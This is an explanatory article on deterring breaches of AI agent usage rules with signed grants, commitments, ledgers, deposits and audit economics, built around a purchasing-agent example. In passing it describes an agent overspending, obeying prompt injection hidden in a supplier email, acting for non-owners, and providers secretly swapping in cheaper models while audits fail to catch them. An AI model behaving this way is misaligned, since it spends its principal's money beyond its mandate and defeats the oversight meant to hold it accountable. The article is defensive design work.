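# How cryptography can deter breaches of AI usage rules when no person is watching

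## What does it mean to deter a breach of AI usage rules without a supervisor?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending messages, editing files, placing orders and making payments, often without anyone approving each step. The people who deploy agents set usage rules, which are stated limits on what the system may do, or on who may use it and for what. Cryptography, the branch of mathematics and computing that deals with secret keys and with data nobody can alter unnoticed, can make it possible to prove a breach afterward and penalize the party behind it. Deterring a breach here means making it unattractive through the prospect of a penalty, although it remains possible.

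A manufacturer might use an AI purchasing agent that a software firm (the operator) runs and that fills orders from the manufacturer's buyers (the users). The agent spends the manufacturer's money, and the manufacturer has set a rule that it may pay only suppliers on a list, with a limit of $500 per payment and 20 payments a day. If everybody goes home on Friday evening for a long weekend, nobody will check the payments until Tuesday morning. From Saturday to Monday, the agent can spend up to $30,000 without breaking the rule.

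### Where blocking and watching fall short

Payment software can enforce much of the rule directly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of blockchain payments by AI agents, recommends putting spending caps and lists of approved payees as close to the wallet as possible, since a program can check whether an amount is under a cap or a name is on a list. *Provable Authority* (2026), whose design rests on a commercial product, gives the example of a payment agent with limits of this kind. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor on its own. A proposal to pay a new vendor $50,000 goes to the person who delegated the authority, and her approval covers only that transaction. Such controls are worth keeping alongside deterrence because they block a forbidden payment before there is anything to penalize.

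These checks still leave gaps. They typically evaluate payments one at a time, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that a series of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. A buyer who wants an $1,800 machine part can have the agent pay for it in four instalments of $450. An agent can also move $20,000 in a few minutes by making twenty payments just before midnight and twenty just after.

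A check can also run at the wrong time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent authorized to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected amount. The buyer's only remaining recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

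There are also breaches that the rule-setter would have wanted. Suppose a cooling pump fails on Sunday and the only firm with a spare is not on the approved list. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues discuss a medical version in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, where a doctor treats an emergency patient whose records belong to another practice. They propose letting her see the records, logging the access, auditing the log and punishing doctors who invent emergencies. They add that prevention alone also does badly when a person must see the data before anyone can tell whether the use is proper, when the norms are still changing too fast to write down, or when checking every action costs more than it saves.

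For an unsupervised agent, the most important gap is that the operator who installed the cap can also lift it. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argue more generally that developers cannot enforce limits alone, because in practice those who deploy agents control what the agents can do.

Live supervision would cover some of this if people could keep it up. Bengio and colleagues write that it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action as chains of actions grow longer. They also report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a weakness, meaning that people who see enough confirmation prompts start to confirm without reading. Lampson (2009) had already described the most common user model in ordinary computer security as "Say OK to any question about security."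 Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often, though nobody is there to do either over the long weekend.

### Who might break the rule

A $900 payment to an unlisted company looks the same on the bank statement whoever caused it. Any of three parties could have.

The user could have broken the rules. For example, a buyer might tell the agent to pay his brother-in-law's company, or describe one purchase as several so that each part falls below the spending cap.

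The operator could also break the rules. A software firm that runs an AI system could raise a limit for an afternoon, or approve a company that pays it a commission, then alter its own records before anyone checks them. This is the hardest case because the operator controls the machine, the records and quite possibly the cryptographic keys.

The agent may also have gone wrong even though the people on both sides were honest. It may have misread an invoice, or treated the supplier list as advice because an order was urgent. It may also have followed instructions that an outsider hid in a supplier's email, which security researchers call prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues cite early documented cases of agents carrying out unauthorised actions for people who were not their owners.

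The distinction matters because a penalty deters only a party that bears it and could have acted differently. A fine on the software firm does not deter the dishonest buyer. It may well push the firm to build a more careful agent, which would reduce the agent's errors indirectly. Whether an AI agent responds to penalties directly is much less settled.

### Preventing, detecting and deterring

Suppose someone could arrange a $900 payment that breaks the rules. Prevention blocks the payment, and detection finds it afterwards. Deterrence happens earlier than either, when the person decides that arranging the payment is not worth it. Detecting a breach therefore deters nobody if no consequences follow, and a penalty cannot deter someone who has never heard of it.

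Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued that security in the physical world depends mainly on deterrence and much less on locks. A burglar can get through most front doors, but the chance of jail, though small, keeps him away because it makes burglary uneconomic. Lampson offers no figures for this, and it is more an argument from experience than a finding. He concludes that a system can be permissive about access if parties are accountable, because its owners can punish misbehaviour or undo it afterwards. They need good evidence to do so, which makes auditing crucial.

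### A definition that does not require a culprit

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, turned this idea into a definition. An entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it breaks the policy, there is a probability above zero that it is, or could be, punished.

The definition is deliberately weak. Even a one-in-a-million chance of punishment satisfies it, and the paper leaves open whether a serious requirement should set a higher threshold, such as one half. The definition also requires only that a violator "could suffer" punishment, so an offender is still accountable when police let a minor offence pass to protect a larger investigation. An operator can therefore be accountable in this sense without being deterred. The size of the penalty needed to deter depends on the odds of punishment and has to be calculated separately.

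Punishment, in turn, means that the violator ends up worse off than if it had not committed the violation. Feigenbaum and colleagues model a system as a sequence of events and give each participant a utility function, a number for how much that participant benefits from each way the events can turn out. Write $T_0$ for everything that happened before the breach and $u$ for the violator's utility. Punishment is automatic if

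$$E[u \mid T_0,\ \text{breach}] \;<\; E[u \mid T_0,\ \text{no breach}],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. The breach itself lowers what the violator can expect, and no further punishing act has to follow.

One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The policy is "bid what the item is truly worth to you". Suppose the item is worth $100 to one bidder. If she bids $120 and her rival bids $110, she wins and pays $10 more than the item is worth to her. If she bids $80 and her rival bids $90, she loses an item she could have had for $90. A false bid can leave her worse off but never better off. This punishment works even though nobody identifies the violator or even establishes that a violation took place.

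Mediated punishment is the familiar kind, in which a later event, such as a verdict or a fine, makes the violator worse off. Its definition needs more care because unrelated luck can also change the violator's position between the breach and the penalty. In an example from Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, Bob shoplifts a rare book, crashes his car into his own mailbox, sells the book for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. The definition should compare his outcome with one in which he still crashes the car and wins the lottery, but the theft and everything that followed from it never happened. Counting money alone, a fine punishes Bob if it exceeds $5,000, even if he is still richer than he was that morning. The theft must also cause the fine, so taking $25,000 from Bob whenever a customer buys a book would not count as punishment, even though it would hurt him.

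The formal definitions overlap somewhat, since a fine that is certain enough also lowers what Bob can expect to gain when he pockets the book. For an agent working alone, the useful distinction is whether a person has to decide on the penalty. A penalty is automatic if the loss follows without anyone deciding on it, and mediated if an authority must look at evidence and impose it. Mediated penalties usually require identifying the offender, but automatic ones may not. In Lampson's proposal against junk email, a sender attaches a link certified by a trusted third party, and if the recipient clicks it, the sender gives a dollar to charity. The recipient still chooses whether to click, but never has to find out who the sender is.

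The model lets a designer judge punishment by its effect on a typical violator, so an unusual violator can profit overall and still count as punished. Feigenbaum and colleagues mention that a few thieves would steal whatever the sentence. Some theorists also object to the word "accountability", which they hold means being called to answer for one's conduct. An auction does not require that of anyone. This is a fair objection to the word, and the paper with Hendler suggests "deterrence" as a possibly better name for the general idea.

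### Five links

A later survey, *Accountability in Computing* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2020), arranges the subject in chronological order: prevention, violation, detection, evidence, judgment or blame, and punishment. When nobody is watching, evidence has to come before detection, because anyone who checks for a breach later has only the evidence left from the time it happened. Deterrence then needs a checkable rule, a record, detection, attribution and a penalty, in that order.

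Deterring a breach without a supervisor requires a rule that can be checked, such as "at most $500 a payment". A penalty for breaking a rule like "buy sensibly" would lead to a dispute over what "sensibly" means. The record has to cover what the agent actually did, and the suspect must not be able to edit it or leave things out. Tamper-evident logs address edits better than omissions. A person or a program then has to find a $900 payment among the other entries, and it has to be traced to the buyer, the operator or a fault in the agent. Finally, the penalty has to cause that party a loss, and a fine does little to a shell company with an empty bank account.

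Automatic penalties can simplify attribution. If the operator has deposited money in advance and forfeits it for any breach, nobody has to work out which employee was responsible. The loss must still fall on a party that could have prevented the breach.

The chance that a breach leads to a penalty can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step along the way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule is clear and 99% of breaches are recorded. Somebody finds 10% of the recorded breaches, the investigation names the right party in 95% of those, and a penalty follows in 95% of the cases where it does. Multiplied together, these figures give a 9% chance that a breach is penalized. Perfecting the record would add only about a tenth of a percentage point, while doubling the chance of detection would raise the total to 18%.

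Feigenbaum and colleagues describe cryptography's role mainly as preserving evidence. Signatures, timestamps and hashes let people store data so that any tampering can be detected, and link the data to a time or to the person who found it. Making a signature stronger does very little if nobody reads the record it protects.

### The cryptographic tools in plain words

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing $500 to $501 in a payment order produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another order with the same hash as the original. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for delegating work to agents, ties each approval to one exact action by including a hash of the action's type, target and parameters in the approval. An approval to pay $480 to supplier 14 therefore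 can't be used to pay $480 to supplier 15.

A **key pair** is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the secret key, and shares the other, the public key. Computing the public key from the secret key is quick, but computing the secret key from the public key is infeasible, so the manufacturer can publish its public key on its website without revealing the secret one.

The owner can use the secret key to compute a **digital signature** on a message, and anyone who has the public key can check it. On Friday the manufacturer signs the supplier list together with the limits. A signed permission that names the actions it covers is called an authorisation, or grant. If an employee of the software firm changes $500 to $5,000, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody used the secret key on exactly this text, but not who, so someone who steals the key can also produce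 valid signatures. Special hardware can guard a key even against the owner of the machine, but this protection is limited.

A **commitment** lets someone fix a piece of data now and reveal it later. Suppose the manufacturer does not want competitors to know its suppliers. On Friday it joins the list to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Outsiders cannot read the list from the hash, a property cryptographers call hiding. Without the random number, a competitor could hash plausible lists until one matched. On Tuesday the manufacturer reveals the list and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. No other list will match it, a property called binding. The manufacturer therefore cannot later remove a supplier to accuse the operator, and the operator cannot claim that the list had one more name on it.

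A **shared ledger** is a record that many independent computers each keep a copy of and add to by an agreed procedure, so no single party can secretly rewrite it. Blockchains are the best-known kind. If the operator posts the hash of its payment record there on Saturday night, then presents a different record for Saturday on Tuesday, the hashes won't match.

A **smart contract** is a program on such a ledger that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. Before the weekend, the operator pays in $10,000. The program returns the money on Wednesday unless somebody first submits a payment order for more than $500 signed by the agent, in which case the deposit goes to the manufacturer. The program needs no judge, but it can act only on what people submit to it. The operator loses nothing over a payment that the agent never signed or a signed one that nobody submits.

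## When is a penalty large enough to deter?

A $10,000 deposit can fail to deter a breach even when the spending limit is only $500. Suppose that on Saturday the operator has the purchasing agent make twenty $500 payments to a shell company the operator secretly owns. The operator gains $10,000. If the chance that anyone ever proves the breach is only 5%, its expected loss from the deposit is $500.

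### The basic condition

The usual way to size a penalty comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

$$E[U] = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* is the value the offender puts on each amount. The simplest case is an offender who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome. If *g* is his gain over the best honest alternative, the offence is worth *g* − *pf* to him. The penalty therefore deters him if

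$$f > \frac{g}{p}.$$

For a gain of $10,000 and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $200,000.

This assumes that the violator keeps the gain even when someone catches him. If the bank reverses the payments on detection, he enjoys the gain only with probability 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes

$$f > \frac{g(1-p)}{p}.$$

That lowers the figure to $190,000. The two results always differ by *g*, because giving back the gain is part of the punishment. Reversing the payments therefore reduces the required penalty by a larger share when detection is more common. Without that reversal, the $10,000 deposit would deter a $10,000 gain only if detection were certain. With it, detection would only need to be slightly more likely than not.

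*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) uses the second condition in a design that penalizes supply-chain firms for contradicting their own signed records. The design divides the required deposit by the number of colluding firms, so two colluders would each need to deposit $95,000. The division works only if both lose their deposits after a single discovery. Cochinescu points out that a firm whose lies are consistent never produces the contradiction that triggers the penalty. Its chance of detection is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

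The probability in these formulas is the chance that every step succeeds, from recording the breach to imposing the penalty. With the invented figures that gave a 9% chance that a breach is penalized, the required penalty is about $111,000. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that penalty.

Not everyone wants to deter every breach. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) base the fine on the harm an act causes rather than the violator's gain, and divide that harm by the probability of detection. Suppose a payment to an unlisted supplier does $2,000 of harm on average and has a 5% chance of being detected. The fine is then $40,000, which makes the expected fine $2,000. That deters a buyer who would pocket a $1,500 kickback, but not one whose factory would lose $6,000 without a spare cooling pump, and the manufacturer would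 probably want that purchase to go ahead. If the rule is meant as a flat ban, the penalty has to be based on the largest gain anyone could make by breaking it.

Becker gave reasons to doubt that very rare checks with enormous penalties are the best way to deter. They seem cheapest if offenders are risk-neutral, because such offenders respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by the penalty. But people with judicial experience generally believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and early estimates for seven felonies in American states agreed. In Becker's model, this means that offenders on balance like risk, so a small chance of a huge loss deters them less than the average loss suggests. The data cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, and a software company may well be more cautious than a burglar. Even so, they give some reason to prefer better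 detection to a larger deposit when either is affordable.

### A guaranteed chance of detection

Usually nobody knows the probability of detection very precisely. For some computations, though, a cryptographic protocol can guarantee a minimum.

The idea comes from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The manufacturer and the software firm could use it to count payments to unlisted suppliers without revealing the manufacturer's list or the firm's payment records to each other. Protocols that withstood arbitrary cheating were too slow for most practical uses, and the fast ones were secure only if everybody followed the instructions. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed an intermediate standard of security, against parties that are willing to cheat but do not want to get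 caught. They thought this described many businesses and political bodies.

Each of their protocols has a deterrence factor, ε. The other party detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, but an undetected attempt may succeed completely. In the basic version, one party, here the software firm, prepares an encrypted form of the computation for the other to run. The firm could rig it to report zero unlisted payments whatever the records contain, so the protocol requires the firm to send two copies. The manufacturer picks one at random, has the firm open it for inspection, and runs the other. If one copy is rigged, the manufacturer picks it for inspection half the time, so ε is 1/2. If the firm sends ten copies and has to open nine, ε rises to 9/10.

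Aumann and Lindell require the probability of detection to be at least ε times the probability of successful cheating, because a firm that cheats in only 1% of its computations cannot be caught in half of them. This makes ε the chance of detection given that a breach occurs, which is what Becker's condition needs. They also require that an honest party is practically never accused, since otherwise any cheater could blame a fault in the protocol.

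Two of their three versions of the definition correspond to the two penalty conditions. In one, a cheat who gets caught may still learn the other side's secrets and so keep the gain. In the strongest, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. The table applies both conditions to a gain of $10,000. The 25% row matches a protocol in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009), which catches cheating with probability 1/4 and uses roughly twice the resources of one that assumes all parties follow the rules. The 2009 protocol requires a majority of the parties to be honest.

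| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if the cheat keeps the gain | Penalty must exceed, if detection removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 90% | $11,111 | $1,111 |

This guaranteed chance of detection covers only the computation, so the software firm could still feed in false payment records. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of false inputs for a company that promises to use a particular certified AI model. The company first publishes a commitment to the model, and each later computation checks the model against it. If the company substitutes another model, the check exposes the switch with a probability just under 1/2. Accepting this lower probability made the check 60 times faster than one built on a standard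 hash function. The check would not detect payment records that were already false when the firm committed to them.

Aumann and Lindell impose no fine and rely on embarrassment and lost reputation to deter cheating. Agrawal and colleagues' protocol can produce a proof of cheating that outsiders can check, which can serve as the basis for a fine or a forfeited deposit.

### One deposit, many rounds

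So far we have treated each breach as a single decision. An AI service that answers requests all day decides whether to cheat on each one, and the same deposit usually covers all of those decisions.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study providers that customers pay to run a particular language model. A provider could secretly run a cheaper model and keep the difference. To discourage this, the system requires each provider to put up a stake, a deposit it can lose. In restaking, the deposit is cryptocurrency that already helps secure the Ethereum blockchain and now also backs another service. A verifier reruns a random sample of requests, and the provider loses a fixed share of its remaining stake each time it is caught cheating.

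The usual test of such a system looks at one round. If *c* is the audit rate, α the share slashed, *S* the stake and Δ the saving from cheating, honesty pays when

$$c\,\alpha\,S \ge \Delta.$$

If the audit rate is 1%, detected cheating slashes 20% of the stake, and cheating saves $1 a round, the stake must be at least $500. At that minimum, the penalty is $100, which equals Becker's *g*/*p* for a $1 gain and a 1% chance of detection.

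After one detected cheat, only $400 of the stake remains. The next detection would cost $80, so the expected penalty for cheating again is 80 cents, less than the $1 it saves. Cheating is profitable from then on, and becomes more so after each further detection.

A provider that foresees this may find it worthwhile to cheat from the beginning. To add up gains and losses over time, Shang and colleagues use a discount factor δ, the present value of a dollar in the next round. In their model it mainly reflects the chance that the provider is still taking part by then. At a discount factor of 0.95, saving $1 in every round is worth $20 today. The expected stake meanwhile shrinks by 0.2% a round, so the expected penalties are worth

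$$\frac{c\alpha S}{1-\delta(1-c\alpha)} = \frac{1}{1-0.95\times 0.998} \approx 19.27$$

dollars. A provider that always cheats comes out 73 cents ahead, even though the system passes the one-round test. To remove that profit, the stake has to satisfy

$$S \ge \frac{\Delta}{c\alpha} + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\Delta.$$

The first term is the one-round stake of $500. The second is the present value of the savings in all later rounds, $19 here, so the total is about $519.

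The correction is small for a provider that expects to leave soon and larger for a more patient one. At a discount factor of 0.99 the stake must be about $599, and at 0.999 about $1,499. As the discount factor approaches 1, the required stake grows without limit. Partial slashing can never take more than the stake in total, so a provider whose future savings are worth more than its stake comes out ahead even if it loses all of it.

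Expelling providers whose stake falls below some minimum barely helps. If the minimum is $50, a provider that starts with $500 and loses a fifth of its stake each time it is caught survives ten detections and is expelled at the eleventh. At a 1% audit rate, that takes about 1,100 rounds of cheating on average, so the threat of expulsion is too distant to matter.

Full confiscation closes the gap if it also ends the relationship. The one-round stake falls to $100, because the provider loses all of it the first time it is caught. Suppose the provider earns $4 a round for honest work, which is worth $80 over time at a discount factor of 0.95. If it cheats, it earns $5 and expects to lose $1, so it also averages $4 a round, but each round carries a 1% chance of being the last. Cheating is therefore worth only about $67 over time. The loss of future business adds the extra deterrence, assuming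 the provider cannot return under another name.

Shang and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy. Their system audits a provider more often after suspicious results, takes a larger share of the stake from providers with worse records, and keeps the stake at risk for a while after the provider asks to withdraw it. In simulations with a deliberately weak starting penalty, this cut the profits of the strongest cheating strategies by 31% to 54%, but they still earned roughly 6% to 9% more than honest work. When the starting penalty was 20% of the stake, the best steady cheating strategy gained about 3%, and at 30% it gained nothing. The formal guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, although the simulations also included others.

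Shang and colleagues calculate that providers on three existing designs, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS, could profit from always cheating, even though all three designs pass the one-round test. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra income is 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn AVS. The audit rates and slashing shares come from the projects' own documents, and the saving from cheating, 15% to 40% of the fee, comes from price differences between models. The calculation assumes that the verifier is honest and that audits never make mistakes.

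I would not put it more strongly than that, because the percentages depend on stakes sitting exactly at the one-round minimum.

By the paper's formula, a stake of about 130 times the fee is sufficient in settings like EigenAI's. Shang and colleagues report actual stakes of 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee, and at that level a strategy of always cheating loses money in their model.

Two other details point the opposite way. Shang and colleagues use discount factors of 0.92 to 0.98 for one-day rounds, but the daily exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5%, imply about 0.985 to 0.995. That would raise the $500 stake to between $566 and $699. The model also treats a round as one request when it counts fees but as one day when it sets the discount factor. If each request counts as a round, a provider that answers 1,000 requests a day and expects to stay for 100 days has about 100,000 future savings.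 If each saving is a quarter of the fee, the required stake is about 25,000 times the fee, well above the reported stakes. The one-round test is flawed, but the calibration does not establish whether the flaw leaves these three services exposed.

### When the violator cannot pay

An operator that owns $50,000 can lose no more than that, even if the penalty is $200,000. At a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most $2,500, so no fine can deter it from a breach worth $10,000. To deter the breach, the chance of detection would have to rise above 20%, or above about 17% if detection also removed the gain. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines up to the offender's entire wealth before considering prison, which a smart contract cannot impose.

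A deposit paid in advance guarantees that the money exists, but it also caps the automatic penalty at what the operator could afford to lock up. Even honest small operators may be unable to raise $200,000.

Penalizing the risky act rather than the damage it causes can reduce the penalty needed. Suppose one in ten payments to unlisted companies is a fraud that costs the manufacturer $5,000. If every fraud and every unlisted payment were detected, a $5,000 penalty for each fraud would have the same expected cost as a $500 penalty for each unlisted payment, but the operator is much more likely to have $500. Polinsky and Shavell describe this as a general advantage of penalizing acts when the parties have limited assets. Usage rules are well suited to this approach because they already describe acts.

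### When the penalty hits an honest party

Larger penalties also make mistakes more expensive. Suppose an automatic check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest actions, and the operator loses its deposit each time. If the purchasing agent uses its full daily allowance, it makes 1,000 payments in 50 days, so an honest operator can expect to lose one deposit in that time. That loss averages $10 a payment if the deposit is $10,000, but $200 a payment if it is $200,000, and no payment may exceed $500. At the larger deposit, the operator would have to pass on the cost or turn down the work.

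Errors also weaken deterrence itself. Polinsky and Shavell write ε_A for the chance that a detected violator escapes by mistake and ε_C for the chance that an innocent party under investigation is penalized by mistake. A violation pays if

$$g > (1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C)\,p f.$$

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence, as mistaken acquittals do, because an honest party also risks losing the money, so breaking the rule adds less to its expected loss. With a 10% chance of a mistaken acquittal and a 5% chance of a mistaken penalty, the penalty for the $10,000 breach has to rise from $200,000 to about $235,000, so each mistaken penalty costs an honest party more.

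The main argument against full confiscation in the services that Shang and colleagues study is that an audit may mistake honest work for cheating. Two honest computers can produce slightly different answers from the same language model because their hardware differs or they round numbers differently. Partial slashing, which takes only part of the stake, limits the provider's loss from a mistaken audit. But if the audit cuts an honest provider's stake from $519 to $415, the remaining stake is too small to deter it from cheating afterwards. The provider would have to top up the stake, or get the money back on appeal, to restore the deterrent.

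Very large automatic penalties are easier to justify when the evidence is almost conclusive. For example, a signed payment order for $900 clearly exceeds a $500 limit, but a judgment that two answers differ suspiciously is much less certain.

### When there is nothing left to lose

If every breach carries the same penalty, a violator has no reason to stop at a small one. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the less harmful act. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim if kidnapping alone already carries the maximum sentence.

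The purchasing agent's deposit stops deterring further breaches once the operator expects to lose all of it. Suppose the agent signs a $900 payment order on Saturday, and the operator knows that a copy sits on a server it cannot reach. The operator then expects to lose the whole $10,000 on Tuesday, so the deposit gives it no reason to avoid paying its shell company on Sunday.

The contract could instead take part of the deposit for each breach, and more for larger breaches, but each deduction must still be large enough to deter. At a 5% chance of detection, a breach that gains $100 requires a penalty of more than $2,000, so a $10,000 deposit covers at most four such penalties. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same conflict in criminal law, where keeping penalties low for minor offences may leave some of them undeterred. They suggest that investigating the more harmful acts more closely can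 help, since a higher chance of detection also raises the expected penalty.

Graduated penalties also bring back the problem of a shrinking stake, which Shang and colleagues warn about. Full confiscation avoids this problem in their model only because the provider's participation ends as soon as it is caught. The purchasing agent would likewise have to lose its power to pay as soon as it lost its deposit. Over a long weekend, a check on Tuesday morning would be too late to ensure this.

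## Which rules can be written so that a breach is provable?

A penalty can be automatic only if a program can recognise the breach without relying on anyone's opinion. This depends largely on how the rule is worded. An exact rule limits facts that can be recorded, such as the payee, the amount, the number of payments or the time. A software rule specifies which model or program must do the work. A rule about meaning, such as "do not assist fraud", depends on what an action amounts to, and honest people can disagree about that.

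The manufacturer could give the purchasing agent rules of all three kinds.

| Rule | Kind | What would prove a breach | What could still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $500 a payment | Exact | One signed payment order for more than $500 | Very little |
| Listed suppliers only | Exact | One signed order and the supplier list | Which version of the list applied |
| At most 20 payments a day | Exact | 21 different signed orders from one day | Whose clock dates them |
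| Only the approved model may choose purchases | Software | Evidence that another model produced the choice | Whether the evidence ties the choice to a model |
| No splitting of purchases to avoid the limit | Meaning | No calculation is enough | Whether several orders were really one purchase |
| No help with fraud | Meaning | No calculation is enough | What the people involved knew and intended |

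The manufacturer can sometimes replace a rule that needs interpretation with an exact one. Instead of banning split purchases, it could cap payments to any one supplier at $500 a day. A program would catch a buyer who pays for an $1,800 part in four instalments on the same afternoon. The cap would also block two unrelated $300 orders from one supplier on the same day, and it would miss the four instalments if they were spread over four days.

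### Proving that the agent broke an exact rule

Suppose every payment order carries a serial number and the agent's signature. Write $p_i$, $a_i$ and $d_i$ for the payee, amount in dollars and date of order $i$, and $L$ for the supplier list. The agent has broken the rule if, for any order,

$$p_i \notin L \quad\text{or}\quad a_i > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad \#\{j : d_j = d_i\} > 20,$$

where the last term counts the orders with the same date.

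The daily limit takes the most care to write. Each order needs a serial number, because otherwise someone could submit the same order 21 times and claim a breach. The rule also has to name a time zone. The date should come from someone other than the operator, such as through a timestamp signed by the bank, because the operator could date Saturday's 21st order as Sunday's.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what people must settle before they look at any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "Every payment the agent made from Saturday to Monday met version 3 of the spending rule" specifies the policy, the actions and the period, while "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the items on the list. To complete the first claim, the parties can name the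 bank's records as the evidence and the calculation above as the rule for reaching a verdict.

Evidence can contradict a claim of this kind, support it, or leave it undecided. One genuine order for $900 contradicts it, even if every other record has disappeared. Supporting it requires evidence about every payment, which the agent's own log cannot provide alone. Because a penalty requires only a contradiction, proving a breach can take far fewer records than proving compliance.

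A breach is harder to prove when it consists of something missing. If a person must approve every payment above $300, the accuser has to show that no approval exists, which requires a complete record of approvals. In one of Zhao's examples, a server's log is lost during a storage migration, and Zhao treats the verdict as undecidable because the log may have contained the approval. The manufacturer could avoid this by requiring the operator to produce the signed approval within a day of being asked, so that failing to produce it is itself the breach. However, an honest operator that lost its files would also be penalized.

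### A signed authorisation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., January 2025) proposes a way for a service to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The paper also explains why instructions to the agent are a weak substitute. If someone gives an agent a credit card number and tells it to keep to a travel budget, the agent might still overspend by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it, and the booking site would have no record of the budget.

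A signed authorisation, or grant, puts the limits where the service can read them. For the long weekend it could work as follows.

1. On Friday, the manufacturer writes a grant that contains the agent's public key, the hash of the supplier list, the $500 and 20-a-day limits, and an expiry time of midnight on Monday. It signs the whole text.
2. On Saturday, the agent wants to buy bearings for $480 from supplier 14. It prepares an order with the recipient, the amount, the hash of the invoice, a serial number and the hash of the grant, and signs the order with its own key.
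3. The bank checks the manufacturer's signature and the expiry time. It checks that the key behind the order's signature is the one in the grant, then compares the order with the limits. It also checks its own count of the day's payments and the serial numbers it has already seen.
4. The bank pays and signs a receipt that contains the hash of the order and the date.

A September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops technical standards for the internet, arranges grants in much the same way, with separate blocks for the permitted actions, the limits and the period of validity. The draft is a proposal and may never become a standard.

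Copying the grant does not help a thief who lacks the agent's secret key, so security depends largely on where the operator keeps that key. A bank that makes every check refuses a $900 order, and the manufacturer loses nothing. If the bank skips a check, the grant and the order together prove the breach to anyone with the two public keys, and the bank's receipt proves that it paid an order it should have refused. The rule should also specify whether signing an excessive order is already a breach or only paying it is. Otherwise, the parties will argue about orders the bank refused.

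### Passing on a narrower permission

The purchasing agent might use a second agent to buy fasteners. The purchasing agent would sign a second grant that contains the second agent's public key and allows payments of up to $200 each, to supplier 14 only, until Saturday evening. The second agent then sends the bank both grants with each order. The bank checks that the manufacturer signed the original grant and that the second was signed with the key named in the original. It rejects the pair if any limit in the second grant is looser than in the original, for example if the purchasing agent writes $2,000 instead of $200.

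The Agent Passport System, a July 2026 IETF draft, applies this principle to the scope of permission, the spending limit, the time allowed and the number of further handovers, among other things.

Letting the second agent use the first one's key would be simpler, but then nobody could tell from the signature on a $900 payment which agent had signed. That matters particularly if different companies run the two agents. IETF meeting notes from July 2026 record a presentation on how helper agents act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so that every request appears to come from that agent.

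The total can exceed the original limit even if no single grant does. Suppose the purchasing agent lets each of two helpers make 20 payments a day, the same number it is allowed itself. Together the helpers could make 40 payments and spend $20,000 a day. If both use the same bank, the bank can count their payments against the manufacturer's original grant. With two banks, the agent has to divide its allowance, for example into 12 and 8. It could still cheat by signing two grants for 12 payments each and sending one to each bank. The two grants together prove that the agent gave away more than it had, but someone has to obtain both, because each looks valid alone.

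*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that the field's two main unsolved problems are limits on totals and enforcing permissions at the moment an agent uses a tool.

### Why a click proves less than a grant

Many agents ask the user to click to confirm an action in the agent's own chat window. Zhao uses a hypothetical firm to show why a record of that click is weak evidence. The firm requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

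A separate server recorded the user's approval of one email three seconds before the agent sent it. The mail system recorded the same recipient and attachment as the approval, so this email followed the rule. Another email went to a press address after the chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account. The server's complete log contains no matching approval, so that email broke the rule, even though the user may well have wanted to send it.

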